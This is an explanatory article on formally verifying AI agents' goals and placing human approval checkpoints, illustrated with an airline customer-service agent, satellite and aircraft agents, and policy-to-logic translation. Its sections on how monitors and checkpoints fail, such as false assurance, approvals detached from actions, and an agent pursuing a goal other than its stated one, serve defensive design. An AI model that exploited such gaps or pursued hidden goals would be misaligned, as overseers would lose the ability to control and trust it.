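# Formal verification of agent goals and human approval checkpoints in autonomous AI systems

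## What it means to verify a goal and to place a checkpoint

An autonomous AI agent pursues a task by choosing and carrying out a sequence of actions. In most current agents, a large language model chooses the actions. There are two main ways to check such an agent before it does something that matters. Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive computer search to show that a program, a plan or a single action meets a precisely written requirement. A human approval checkpoint is a point where the agent must stop until a person approves, changes or rejects what it proposes. Computer scientists developed formal verification for software and hardware long before language models existed, but its use on agents that plan as they act is only a few years old.

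A passenger writes to an airline's customer-service agent, "cancel my reservation and refund me." The agent can affect the booking system only through tool calls, each of which reads from or changes an outside system, such as fetching the reservation or cancelling it. The agent's plan is the sequence of steps it intends to carry out, including any branches, such as cancelling if the fare is refundable and explaining if it is not. The trace is the record of what the agent actually did, in order, with the inputs and results of every call. The agent's goal is what it is trying to bring about, which may differ from both the request and the outcome. The passenger wants the money back, but the agent might be trying to end the conversation with a satisfied customer, and the outcome might be a cancelled booking and no refund.

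Whether the agent may grant the request depends on the fare. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints the rules for such an agent from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a second language model plays the customer. Anyone can cancel within 24 hours of booking, or later if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business-class passengers can cancel, but economy passengers need travel insurance that covers their reason. Once the passenger has flown any part of the trip, the agent must hand the case to a human. The refund reaches the original payment method in five to seven business days. The booking software does not check the fare rules, so a cancellation that breaks them goes through.

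### Four things called verifying a goal

People use "verifying the agent's goal" to mean four different things. A proof today can address two of them: a goal that a programmer has written explicitly into a program, and whether a plan or action obeys a specification. It cannot establish that the specification matches what the user meant, or what goal a trained neural network is actually pursuing.

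In some agents, the goal is an entry in the program, alongside a list of beliefs and a set of plans for reaching each goal. Researchers have built agents for unmanned aircraft and satellites this way. Model checking, an automatic search through every reachable state of a model for a violation, can show, for example, that an agent never adopts the goal of cancelling a booking while it believes that the passenger has not agreed. The proof covers the agent's choice of goal but not the consequences, so the agent could still cancel a passenger's seat if it wrongly believes that the passenger has agreed.

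A specification is a statement in a formal language of what an agent must or must not do, and a person or language model has to translate it from ordinary English. The airline's policy shows how the translation can go wrong. It requires an explicit "yes" from the passenger before any action that updates the booking database, then lists the actions in brackets: booking, modifying flights, editing baggage, upgrading the cabin, updating passenger information. The list omits cancelling, probably by oversight, since cancelling also updates the database and the online shop's policy in the same benchmark does name it. A translator who followed the list would produce a specification that lets the agent cancel without asking, and every later proof would be about that specification. Software can compare a translation with a correct formula if an expert has already written one, but a new request comes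 with no such formula. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, lists proving a translation correct among the open problems.

Much of the formal work on language-model agents takes the specification as given and checks that a plan or a single action obeys it. Proof is possible here because the specification and the plan or action are both formal objects.

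Verifying what goal a trained network is pursuing is harder. A language model's weights contain no entry marked "goal", and the same trace can fit more than one goal. An agent pursuing the passenger's refund and an agent pursuing good customer ratings might make identical calls on every booking tested. Impossibility theorems also limit what any general procedure could decide about the behaviour of arbitrary programs.

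### Specification, verification, enforcement

Dantas and colleagues divide the work into three steps. Specification turns a human requirement into a formal property, φ. Verification determines whether the plan π = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ), a finite sequence of actions, satisfies that property, written π ⊨ φ. Enforcement responds when the plan does not satisfy φ, such as by blocking an action or substituting a safer one. The later two steps do not catch an error in specification, so a checker working from a wrong φ can report no violation for a dangerous plan. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance.

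The usual language for φ is temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time. Here is a confirmation rule for the airline agent, for any reservation r:

(¬cancel(r) **U** confirm(r)) ∨ **G** ¬cancel(r)

The sign ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or", **U** means "until" and **G** means "at every step". The formula means that either the agent does not cancel reservation r until the passenger has confirmed that cancellation, or it never cancels r. The second half is needed because "until" alone would require a confirmation to arrive eventually, and a passenger who changes their mind has broken no rule.

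A runtime monitor applies such a rule while the agent is working: it is a program that checks each proposed action against the specification and blocks violations before they take effect. Kamath and colleagues built one called Agent-C. Their rule for a shop's cancellation tool carries over to the airline almost unchanged, and in first-order logic it has this form:

∀t. cancel(r) at t ⇒ ∃t′ < t. confirm(r) at t′

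The rule requires a confirmation for r to enter the trace before the agent cancels r. When the language model proposes a cancellation, Agent-C adds the call to the trace so far, translates the trace and the rule into logic, and passes both to a solver. The solver looks for any continuation of the trace that would satisfy the rule. If it finds none, Agent-C blocks the call and the model has to generate another. No later step can repair a cancellation that came before the confirmation, so Agent-C rejects it at once. Rules about future steps are more permissive. If an agent must close every file it opens, a trace with an open file still passes, because a later call could close it.

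A checker is sound if it misses no violation, and complete if it refuses no correct plan. Either property alone is easy to achieve, since a monitor that blocks everything is sound and one that lets everything through is complete. Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C is sound, meaning that if a trace complies and Agent-C releases a tool call, the trace with that call added also complies. They assume that no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime, which may be optimistic for a busy booking system. Agent-C is not complete in practice, because it discards any call that the solver does not find compliant, and it can lose a correct call when the solver runs out of time (two minutes per check in the experiments). Dantas and colleagues report that no study in their review combines soundness and completeness with the ability to handle long, open-ended plans.

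The proof also covers only part of the human approval process. In Agent-C, the confirmation is itself a tool call, which the language model makes to record the passenger's approval. The solver establishes that this record precedes the cancellation, but not that the passenger said yes. Even a real yes may come from someone who isn't entitled to give it. In one of the hostile test conversations that Kamath and colleagues wrote, the simulated customer asks to cancel somebody else's reservation and is allowed to confirm once the agent reads out the details. The confirmation rule alone would permit this cancellation, so a separate rule about who owns the booking has to block it.

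Two measures of success follow from all this. Conformance is the share of tasks that the agent completed or attempted without any violation. The safe success rate is stricter:

safe success rate = (tasks completed correctly and without violation) ÷ (all tasks)

An agent that refuses every request scores 100% on conformance and zero on safe success. A gap also appeared on τ-bench's 50 ordinary airline tasks, where Agent-C raised the conformance of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 70% to 100% but its safe success rate only from 42% to 43.5%. Preventing the violations mostly did not turn failed tasks into finished ones.

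### Where the checkpoint goes

A person can notice that a cancellation is not what the passenger meant even when it satisfies every formal rule. The system has to suspend the agent to give a person that chance. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines an operation in which the software registers the pending decision with a higher authority and resumes execution only when that authority responds. Escalation here means sending a proposed action to a person instead of allowing or blocking it automatically. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems in which the reviewer can edit an action's parameters before approving it, and others, such as the coding agent Devin, that present a whole plan for a single decision.

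*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three positions for a checkpoint. The most familiar is before the action, as when the airline agent reads out the reservation and the refund and waits for approval.

A checkpoint can also come after the agent acts but before the action takes lasting effect. In a pull request, for example, the agent writes a change to the code, and a person reads it before it enters the shared codebase. The reviewer sees the result itself, not a description of what the agent intends. For the airline, this kind of checkpoint would require a booking system that can hold a cancellation as pending.

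Or the agent runs on by itself until a risk signal appears. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple rule of this kind:

escalate ⇔ p < τ, or the action is irreversible, or cost > B

Here p is the estimated probability of success, τ is a confidence threshold, and B is the amount the agent may spend without approval. If the airline classes cancellation as irreversible, every cancellation goes to a person, however confident the agent is and however cheap the ticket. This is useful because an agent that is confidently wrong never triggers the first condition.

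Irreversible actions matter most because checking them afterward does little good. The agent can correct a wrong departure time it gave the passenger, but once it has cancelled the booking, the airline may sell the seat to someone else. Inspecting the trace the next morning can explain the mistake but not undo it. Reviewers also have limited attention. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a dilemma in which too many prompts lead users to click "approve" by reflex, while too few let irreversible damage through. The decline in a reviewer's attention as approval requests accumulate is called approval fatigue. The proposed remedy is to sort actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much harm a mistake would do. Software then blocks the dangerous actions, allows the low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. This depends on sorting the actions correctly,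 because nobody will review a cancellation that has been misclassified as low-risk.

A checkpoint in the right place can still fail if the approval is not tied to the action that follows. In older software workflows, the person who approved a change typically also held the credential to carry it out. An agent may now hold that credential while the human reviews the change elsewhere, so the change can go ahead without the approval, as *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out. A log entry reading "Alice approved" is little help because it does not identify which version of the work she saw or which policy was in force. *Guarded Commits* proposes comparing a structured record of the approval with the pending action at the moment of commitment. A passenger's approval of "cancel, with $400 back" should not authorise "cancel, with nothing back". Agent-C's rule for the shop would not catch that switch,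 since it matches only the name of the action and the order number.

### How strong the evidence is

The review by Dantas and colleagues covers 38 studies published between 2022 and 2026, which a single reviewer selected from 71 records after searching six databases between 20 and 29 May 2026. It grades nine principal claims with GRADE, a clinical research scheme for rating how close a reported figure probably is to the true one. Seven claims received the lowest grade, Very Low, meaning that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one; two received Moderate and none High. One of the seven is the claim that runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformance in closed domains, which is based on Agent-C and one other system. Each of the seven is supported by only one or two studies in narrow settings, though a Very Low grade does not make a claim false. The grades are,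 if anything, generous, because every claim started at High, whereas GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at Low. The review advises readers who prefer the stricter start to lower each rating by one level. Three of the review's authors screened the results of a repeated search in September 2026 and agreed well with one another. They also found ten relevant papers that the original search had missed, although the papers predated it.

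## Model checking aircraft and satellite agents whose goals are written in their programs

A belief-desire-intention agent is one whose program stores its goals as readable entries, alongside its beliefs and plans. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) built such agents for satellites, rescue robots and a car, and used model checking to examine the decisions each one could make.

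Satellites are a natural test case because people often can't contact them. A satellite in low Earth orbit circles the planet in about 90 minutes, and a ground station can contact it for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass. If a fuel line ruptures between contacts, the satellite has to respond by itself.

### How the satellite agent decides

Beliefs are the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals. Intentions are the goals it is pursuing now, each with a plan selected for it. These terms refer to data structures in the agent's program. For example, the satellite "believes" that thruster x is broken if broken(x) is in its belief store or follows from what is there.

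Dennis and colleagues wrote the agents in Gwendolen, a programming language in which every plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. Slightly simplified, one of the satellite's plans is:

+broken(X) : {**B** repairable(X), ¬**B** fixed(X), ¬**B** aborted} ← change_line(X)

The trigger is a new belief that thruster X is broken. The guard, in braces, lists what the agent must and must not believe before it can use the plan: the thruster is repairable, the agent has no record of having already fixed it, and it has not abandoned the manoeuvre. The body is the action, switching to the other fuel line. Gwendolen treats anything missing from the belief store as not believed.

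The agent doesn't handle raw measurements. A conventional feedback controller flies the satellite, and a layer of software between the two, the abstraction engine, turns sensor readings into beliefs that are either present or absent. Suppose the satellite's goal is to hold the middle position in a line of satellites. Its decisions might run like this:

1. The agent reads its current beliefs. None of them places it near the middle position.
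2. It looks for a plan that serves the goal. Since it is out of position and no thruster is broken, the matching plan adds a smaller goal, to reach the position first.
3. It has no route, so it requests one from the software that calculates trajectories, passes the route to the controller, and waits for the belief close_to(middle).
4. On the way, the fuel pressure in thruster x drops below the threshold. The abstraction engine adds broken(x), which triggers the repair plan. The thruster is still on the first of its two fuel lines, so it counts as repairable, and the agent orders the switch.
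5. The abstraction engine removes broken(x), and the agent records the thruster as fixed. Once close_to(middle) arrives, the agent tells the controller to hold position.

If thruster x breaks again, the guard on the repair plan no longer matches. A different plan drops the goal of holding position, informs the leader (a separate agent that assigns the satellites their positions), and shuts off the thrusters.

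### Examining every run

The model checker AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) tries all of these sequences, within limits that the researchers set, while testing would try only some. It extends Java PathFinder, a modified version of the software that runs Java programs. Wherever a program could go more than one way, Java PathFinder saves the state, follows one option to its end, then returns and follows the others. Gwendolen's interpreter is a Java program, so AJPF can check the code that the satellite would run. Many other model checkers work on a simplified model of the code.

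To check the agent, the researchers replaced the satellite with a random generator. Each time the agent acts, the generator sends it a random selection of beliefs and messages, and AJPF explores every possible selection. For example, a requested route may or may not arrive, and a thruster may break just as the agent gets into position. The researchers identified the beliefs to include by reading the abstraction engine's code. They also assumed that reasoning takes no time, so the inputs change only when the agent acts.

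AJPF's specifications combine temporal logic with operators that read the agent's data structures. **B**(f) is true if f follows from the belief store, and **G**(f) if f is in the set of goals. **I**(f), "the agent intends f", needs both a goal f and a selected plan for achieving it. **A**(f) refers to the agent's latest action. Because **G** now stands for a goal, the sign □ replaces it for "at every step". A rule that an aircraft never intends a manoeuvre unless it believes the route is clear would be:

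□(**I**(manoeuvre) ⇒ **B**(route_clear))

Dennis and colleagues proved a close relative of this rule for a car with adaptive cruise control, namely that the car accelerates only when it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front:

□(**A**(accelerate) ⇒ **B**(safe))

The agent has a plan for accelerating towards the speed limit and another for accelerating when the driver presses the pedal. Both guards require the belief "safe". If a programmer had left it out of the pedal plan, this run would break the rule:

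1. The car is too close to the one in front, so "safe" is missing from the belief store. The agent's goal is to reach the speed limit, but the plan for that goal waits.
2. The driver presses the accelerator, and the belief driver_accelerates arrives.
3. The faulty guard matches, and the agent accelerates.
4. **A**(accelerate) is now true and **B**(safe) is false.

AJPF would return this run as a counterexample, which shows the programmer where the fault is. AJPF found no such run with the guard intact.

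Some of the same researchers wrote an agent for an unmanned aircraft and checked it against three of the Rules of the Air, which human pilots must follow. An aircraft that meets another head-on must turn right. Near an aerodrome, it must make its turns to the left unless told otherwise. The formal version of the left-turn rule covers only turns made for navigation, presumably because an aircraft could meet another head-on near an aerodrome. The remaining rule is a human approval checkpoint: an aircraft may not taxi without permission from air traffic control. In AJPF's language, it becomes:

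□(**B**(taxiing) ⇒ **B**(clearance_given))

### Results and the state explosion

The satellite checks ran on a dual-core laptop. Each row of the table gives a property that AJPF confirmed. The number of states is for the agent's program combined with the automaton that tracks the property.

| Property confirmed by Dennis and colleagues | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No thruster breaks: if the satellite gets a route and the route works, it eventually believes it is holding the middle position | 33 | 10 s |
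| Thruster x can break but is always fixable: the satellite still eventually believes it is holding the position | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| Any of three thrusters can break: given a route, the satellite eventually believes either that it is holding the position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| A follower reports that it is holding its position only if it believes it is | 472 | 3 min 15 s |
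| The leader never believes it has assigned one satellite to two positions | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
| If all followers respond, a leader that believes they are in a square eventually believes they are in a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

Model checking also found faults in the satellite code that testing in simulation and on a physical test rig had missed, which is probably the study's best evidence for the method. In these cases, information changed faster than the plans allowed for. For example, a report of a newly broken thruster could arrive after the agent had already aborted, or a repaired thruster could break again. The programmers added plans to cover these cases.

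Each belief that may or may not arrive doubles the number of combinations to explore. The check without thruster failures had two such beliefs, giving four combinations each time the agent acts. The check with three breakable thrusters had eight, giving up to 256. Computer scientists call this growth state explosion, and it forced the researchers to simplify their checks. In the check where thruster x is always fixable, they assumed the other two thrusters could not break, because including those failures made the problem too large to build in reasonable time. The checks on the leader and its followers excluded all thruster failures and assumed that no agent sends false messages.

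AJPF is also slow for each state it visits, since it runs the real program. Yang and Holvoet (2024), in *Model Checking of vGOAL*, cite a property that took AJPF nine hours to check and another model checker, SPIN, 65 seconds. SPIN is faster because it checks a translation of the agent program, so its proofs are only useful if the translation behaves like the original. Yang and Holvoet address this with vGOAL, a language for specifying agents' decisions. Their software translates a vGOAL specification into a model for the fast checker NuSMV, and they prove that the model behaves equivalently to the specification. They have not yet timed this method against AJPF on the same agents.

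Even so, the state explosion returned in a vGOAL test with three warehouse robots that carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to a drop-off point. With one identical delivery per robot, the model had 1,799 states and the whole process took about a minute and a half. With three deliveries each, it had 45,743 states and took more than seven hours. NuSMV accounted for 24 minutes of that time, and building the model took the rest.

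Yang and Holvoet therefore also offer a quicker search for errors. It checks each robot alone with its different deliveries, then checks the three robots together in each of the eight ways of giving them one delivery apiece. For the largest case, this cut model-building time from 25,023 seconds to 1,462. The eleven smaller models have 24,355 states in total, compared with 45,743 in the full model, so the search skips a large part of the problem. Yang and Holvoet prove that any error it finds is real, but not that it finds every error. The search is therefore useful for debugging but cannot prove the system safe. For example, it could miss a conflict that arises only when one robot starts its second delivery while another is still on its first.

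### Verifying choices instead of outcomes

Every row of the table above is about what an agent believes or reports, not where a satellite is. Dennis and colleagues chose this deliberately. They replace the traditional safety property □¬bad, which means that nothing bad ever happens, with □**B**(¬bad), which they gloss as the agent never believing that something bad happens. The formula is stricter than the gloss, since an agent with no beliefs would satisfy the gloss but not the formula. The rule for the car is strict in the same way, because it requires a positive belief in safety before the car accelerates.

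Their main argument is that nobody can model the physical world completely. A proof that a satellite will reach its position depends on assumptions about thrusters, sensors and orbits, and if those assumptions sit inside a large model, even the people who built it may not notice them. Verifying the agent's choices first, then adding assumptions about the world as separate statements, keeps those assumptions visible. For example, the group used AJPF to prove that a rescue robot searching a three-by-three grid either believes at some point that it sees a human or eventually believes it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot actually finds the human, they had to assume that its sensors are correct, its motors work, and the human stays still. If the human can move, the proof fails, because the robot and the human may never be in the same square at the same time.

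In many of these systems, the agent replaces a human pilot or operator. Aircraft certification usually assumes that a pilot who has the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe, and nobody can inspect a pilot's intentions to confirm it. Model checking can confirm it for an agent whose goals are written in its program. The check also distinguishes an agent that causes harm through a mistaken belief from one that knowingly chooses a dangerous action.

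A false sensor reading can lead the unmanned aircraft to act unsafely without breaking the taxi rule. Suppose it picks up a clearance meant for another plane, stores clearance_given, and taxis into the path of a landing aircraft. The rule holds at every step because the agent believed it had permission. Agent-C could likewise satisfy its rule while wrongly believing that the passenger had confirmed.

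The model checker gives the agent every combination of the chosen inputs, including ones that make no physical sense, such as a driver who brakes and accelerates at once, so the proof covers how the agent responds to a false reading. It can't establish whether a reading is false, or what happens in the world if the agent acts on it. Dennis and colleagues state that their guarantees concern the system's decisions and not its external effects, and for the car they assume that other software calculates "safe" correctly. As future work, they suggest proofs that start from a sensor's reliability, such as being correct 98% of the time, and derive how often the agent avoids believing it has reached a bad state.

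The argument is convincing as a way to divide the work. Engineers can verify the decisions with one method and the sensors with another, then combine the results. But Dennis and colleagues go further, saying that the "most crucial aspect" of verification is to show that the agent never deliberately chooses what it believes is unsafe. That seems too strong for a system whose sensors are its weakest part, because most of its accidents would come from acting on false beliefs.

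### Robots for nuclear sites

The method could plausibly be used at nuclear sites, where regulators want to know why a robot does what it does. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design in which a belief-desire-intention agent makes the high-level decisions, such as which waypoint to visit next, and neural networks do narrower jobs, such as classifying camera images. AJPF could check the agent's decisions before deployment. An inspector could also ask why the robot can't go to a particular waypoint, and the software would try out the instruction internally and report which rule blocks it. Luckcuck and colleagues had not built the system when they described it.

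*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) later applied a narrower design to a small wheeled inspection robot. Ordinary, unverified navigation software drives the robot, while a separate Gwendolen agent monitors the distance readings and must stop the robot when an obstacle comes within 5 cm. This agent is in effect a runtime monitor for a physical machine. The researchers checked the agent with AJPF, used Dafny to verify the code that connects it to the robot, and tested the whole system in simulation and in a laboratory. Their proofs do not cover the processing of sensor data, the software that carries messages between the robot's components, or the safety of the robot as a whole. Confining the proof to one small agent with one rule limits the state explosion and lets people trust the stop rule without verifying the navigation software, although the rule would still fail if the distance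 sensor were faulty.

### Why the method does not carry over to language models

A language-model agent can be described in much the same terms as the satellite. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) applies the belief-desire-intention scheme to such agents, treating structured plans or queued tool calls as intentions. It also describes "adoption filters", which determine when a candidate goal becomes an intention, for example after a person approves it. The scheme helps show where a checkpoint could go, but AJPF depends on two properties of the satellite's program that a language model lacks.

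One difference is that the satellite agent's stored entries control its actions. If the belief that a thruster is repairable disappears from the store, the repair plan cannot run. An airline agent built on a language model can write "goal: refund the passenger" in a notes file, but nothing in the model forces its next tool call to depend on that line. The agent might pursue something else and leave the note unchanged. A proof about the note would therefore not establish what the agent is pursuing, and the model has no other goal store against which to evaluate **G** or **I**.

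This kind of checking also requires someone to be able to list what the agent might receive and do. The satellite's largest check involved eight possible beliefs and a few pages of plans. A passenger can type anything to the airline agent, and the model computes its response from billions of learned numbers, with no guards to inspect. An abstraction engine could reduce each message to a few fixed categories, but it would discard much of what makes a language model useful, and somebody would have to show that it sorts the messages correctly.

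The ordinary software around the model and the actions that pass through that software remain open to formal checking. *Agents as Software* (2026) sets out a research agenda for such checking, with specifications written over formal models of an agent's executions.

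## Turning a plain-language request into a formal specification

Agent-C and AJPF both start from a formula that someone has already written. When a user states a goal in plain English, a language model often has to write the formula, and a mistake in it can give false assurance even if the later proofs are sound.

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, illustrate this with a program that should sort a list. Suppose the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order:

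∀i, j. i < j ⇒ output[i] ≤ output[j]

The formula is well formed, and a correct sorting program satisfies it. So does a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. The verifier can't detect the omission, since its only inputs are the program and the formula.

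### A refund rule with two readings

Policies written for customers add a further problem because their wording may be ambiguous. Under Ryanair's refund policy, passengers may be entitled to a refund if their flight leaves at least five hours late. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues point out that this rule doesn't settle whether someone who took the late flight anyway can claim. Other parts of the policy state that the passenger must not have travelled, but this rule doesn't include that condition.

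Let late(r) mean that the flight on reservation r left at least five hours late, and flew(r) that the passenger was on it. Leaving aside other grounds for a refund, the two readings are:

Reading A: □(refund(r) ⇒ late(r))

Reading B: □(refund(r) ⇒ (late(r) ∧ ¬flew(r)))

Now take this plan:

1. Fetch reservation r. The record shows a six-hour delay and a passenger who flew.
2. Refund the fare to the original card.
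3. Tell the passenger that the money is on its way.

The plan satisfies reading A but violates reading B. A runtime monitor using formula A would release the refund, one using formula B would block it, and both would be working correctly. If the translator chose the wrong reading, the airline either pays refunds it doesn't owe or refuses refunds it owes.

Both formulas also only limit refunds, so an agent that never pays anyone satisfies both. If late passengers are owed the money, the specification needs another rule, in which ◇ means "eventually":

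□((late(r) ∧ asked(r)) ⇒ ◇refund(r))

The word "may" in the policy leaves open whether the airline intended this rule at all.

### What Planetarium measured

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024) measured how often language models correctly translate English descriptions of planning tasks into PDDL, the planning domain definition language. PDDL describes a task in two files. The domain file lists the possible actions, with the conditions and effects of each. The problem file gives the objects, the starting state and the goal. Each model received the domain file and an English description, and wrote the problem file. A conventional planner can then look for a plan, and any plan it finds will be correct for whatever problem the file describes.

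Earlier evaluations often accepted a translation if a planner could solve the resulting problem. This test is too lenient, because a solvable problem may have nothing to do with the request. Comparing the text with a reference answer is too strict, because the same goal can be written in many ways. For example, in a world with two blocks, a table and a robot arm, a model could translate "put block 1 on block 2" as just on(b1, b2), or it could add that block 2 is on the table, nothing is on block 1 and the arm is empty. The two goals are equivalent because the extra facts follow from the first one. A planner could also solve on(b2, b1), but that goal puts the blocks in the wrong order.

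Planetarium's software compares the model's file with the reference in three steps:

1. It turns each file into a graph that links objects to the facts about them.
2. It adds to each goal every fact that must be true in all the goal states reachable from the start.
3. It searches for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the two graphs identical.

Some requests, such as "make a tower of height 3", leave the choice of objects open. For these, the software compares the starting states and the goals separately, so any three blocks will do. Zuo and colleagues prove that the test accepts a file exactly when it describes an equivalent problem. They made it efficient for three simple domains (stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles), but it doesn't extend automatically to others. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) applies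 this kind of test in the same three domains and uses structural comparison for depot, logistics and satellite problems.

Of the files GPT-4o produced without examples, 96.1% were syntactically valid, 94.4% were solvable, and 24.8% were correct. The best model, a version of Gemma 2 27B fine-tuned on the task, was correct 34.2% of the time. Dantas and colleagues cite these two correctness rates to support their finding that specification is the bottleneck in making agents safe. They call the combination of valid syntax and wrong meaning the "translation problem."

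The figures match the original paper, but they cover only two of the models tested, and some of the others scored lower. A large share of the errors came from type declarations rather than misread goals. The models often declared types for the objects, as other published versions of these domains do, although the domain file they were given had no types. Accuracy rose sharply when the researchers ignored these declarations, so GPT-4o probably interpreted more than a quarter of the goals correctly, even if it wrote the file incorrectly.

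Newer models do much better on some tasks. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six of them on goals that video game testers had written informally. All six were correct more than 92% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 96%. The researchers work for a company, Filuta AI. Their task looks narrower than Planetarium's because it covers testing goals, not whole problem files. In *ALPSBench*, nine recent models had to write the domain file itself for 24 unfamiliar domains. Their syntax was mostly valid and their plans ran, but the plans rarely passed validation. These scores can't be compared directly with the 24.8%, but the gap between valid syntax and correct meaning clearly persists when a model has to describe an unfamiliar domain.

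For temporal logic, *NeuroSTAR* (2026) reports accuracies of 96.4% and 100% on two strict test sets. The system generates several candidate formulas, finds where their meanings differ, and uses those differences to steer the models towards a single formula. But before the test, the researchers removed 48.43% of the existing benchmark data after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies in it. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that the system can handle sentences like Ryanair's refund rule.

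### How Amazon turns a policy into logic

An and colleagues describe Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), a commercial service from Amazon Web Services that checks whether a chatbot's answer follows from a written policy. ARc doesn't check an agent's actions, but it also has to translate plain language into a formal language, once for the policy and again for every answer.

The policy becomes logic in four stages:

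1. Software splits the document into passages. A language model picks out the statements that can become rules and writes them in SMT-LIB, a standard language for logic solvers. For example, a park's policy that low-season admission costs 75% of the regular fee becomes (=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee))), where => means "implies".
2. If the output contains an error such as bad syntax, the software returns it to the model with the reason.
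3. The software combines the passages. It merges variables whose descriptions are similar and renames those that share a name but differ in meaning.
4. People can then check the result, although this stage is optional. The software flags unused variables and contradictory rules. Reviewers can read each rule in logic or in English generated from fixed templates, and they can run test questions whose answers they know. A solver can generate further test cases.

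When the chatbot answers a question, three language models each translate the exchange into premises P, the facts it takes as given, and a conclusion C. A solver then compares the meanings of the translations:

confidence(P, C) = (translations that entail P ⇒ C without entailing ¬P) ÷ (all translations)

By default, all three translations must agree. If they disagree, ARc reports an ambiguity and does not approve the answer. If they agree, the solver tests the claim against the policy's rules, M. The answer is "valid" if the rules and the claim's premises, P, imply its conclusion, C (M ∧ P ⊨ C), and "invalid" if they imply that C is false. It is "satisfiable" if C could be true or false, and "impossible" if the premises contradict the rules.

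The park's policy shows how formal logic can catch an error that language models miss. Seniors get 40% off admission but pay a $10 processing fee. If they pay part of the admission with discounted credits, the senior discount falls to 25%. A 10% tax applies to the "final expense". A senior asks whether $35.40 is enough for a low-season visit, and the chatbot wrongly says no. The visit costs $35.75 without credits, but $35.34 with $15 worth of credits, which cost $9. ARc finds this combination, whereas Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer.

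Even this result depends on how "final expense" is translated. ARc applies the tax to the $32.125 that the visitor spends. If "final expense" meant the admission fee of $38.125, the visit with credits would cost $35.94, and the chatbot would be right.

An and colleagues tested ARc on 563 answers to questions about policy documents, 377 of which were correct. They ran each answer through ARc three times, for 1,689 decisions, and nobody corrected the translated policies first. For comparison, they asked language models to judge the same answers directly, without using formal logic.

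| Method tested by An and colleagues | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Share of approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, one translation | 27 | 317 | 92.2% |
| ARc, two of three translations must agree | 14 | 191 | 93.2% |
| ARc, all three must agree | 10 | 169 | 94.4% |
| Three language-model judges, all must agree | 30 | 366 | 92.4% |

The strictest setting has a reported soundness of 99.4%. Soundness here is not the logical property that Kamath and colleagues proved for Agent-C but a measured rate:

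soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved ÷ all decisions) = 1 − 10/1,689

An and colleagues measured the share of all requests that did not end in a wrong approval, because companies that run chatbots want to know how often a request will end in one. A checker that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure. For someone holding an approved answer, the relevant figure is the share of approvals that were correct, which was 94.4%, so about one approval in 18 was wrong. That is only two percentage points better than the language-model judges, which approved more than twice as many correct answers.

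ARc also withheld approval from 85% of the correct answers. An earlier version of the paper under the same title (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) reported almost the same trade-off, with 99.2% soundness and 84% of correct answers unapproved. An and colleagues defend the trade-off by arguing that a chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass the customer to a person. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. But ARc itself judged the revised answers, so the increase doesn't show how many were correct.

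AWS's *Prove It Part 2*, a promotional article for startups, says that automated reasoning "never asserts something it cannot prove". The ten wrong approvals don't contradict this, because in each case the solver proved that the translated conclusion followed from the translated premises and rules. Unless a test label was wrong, the error must have been in a translation. A customer who took the claim to be about the English answer would have been falsely assured that all ten were correct.

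### Asking the user to choose

When ARc's translations disagree, it displays two of them with a case that fits one but not the other. For the refund rule, the airline's staff could see the question, "A passenger's flight left six hours late, and she took it. Can she have a refund?" Their answer selects a formula, so they don't have to read any logic.

The method interrupts someone with a question and takes extra computing to find the disagreement. ARc's three translations add 5 to 15 seconds to each check. The method can also reveal only the readings that the models produce. If all three translations add the condition that the passenger must not have flown, they agree, and nobody is asked about it. Agreement between models trained on similar text is weak evidence that they have translated an unusual policy correctly.

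It also matters who chooses between the readings. The passenger has a reason to prefer reading A, but the choice belongs to the airline. Bayless and colleagues write that only people with authority can settle what a policy was meant to say. For a personal request, such as "book me something cheap", the user is the right person to ask.

### Breaking the request into parts

Shorter statements are easier to translate and check. Lara and Sharma's *Introducing Interwhen* presents an open-source tool from Microsoft Research that works with short statements. A language model breaks a shop's policy into small properties, such as the rule that a refund must go to the original payment method, and generates Python code to check each one. A person can review the code once, and the tool then fills in the details of each conversation as the agent works.

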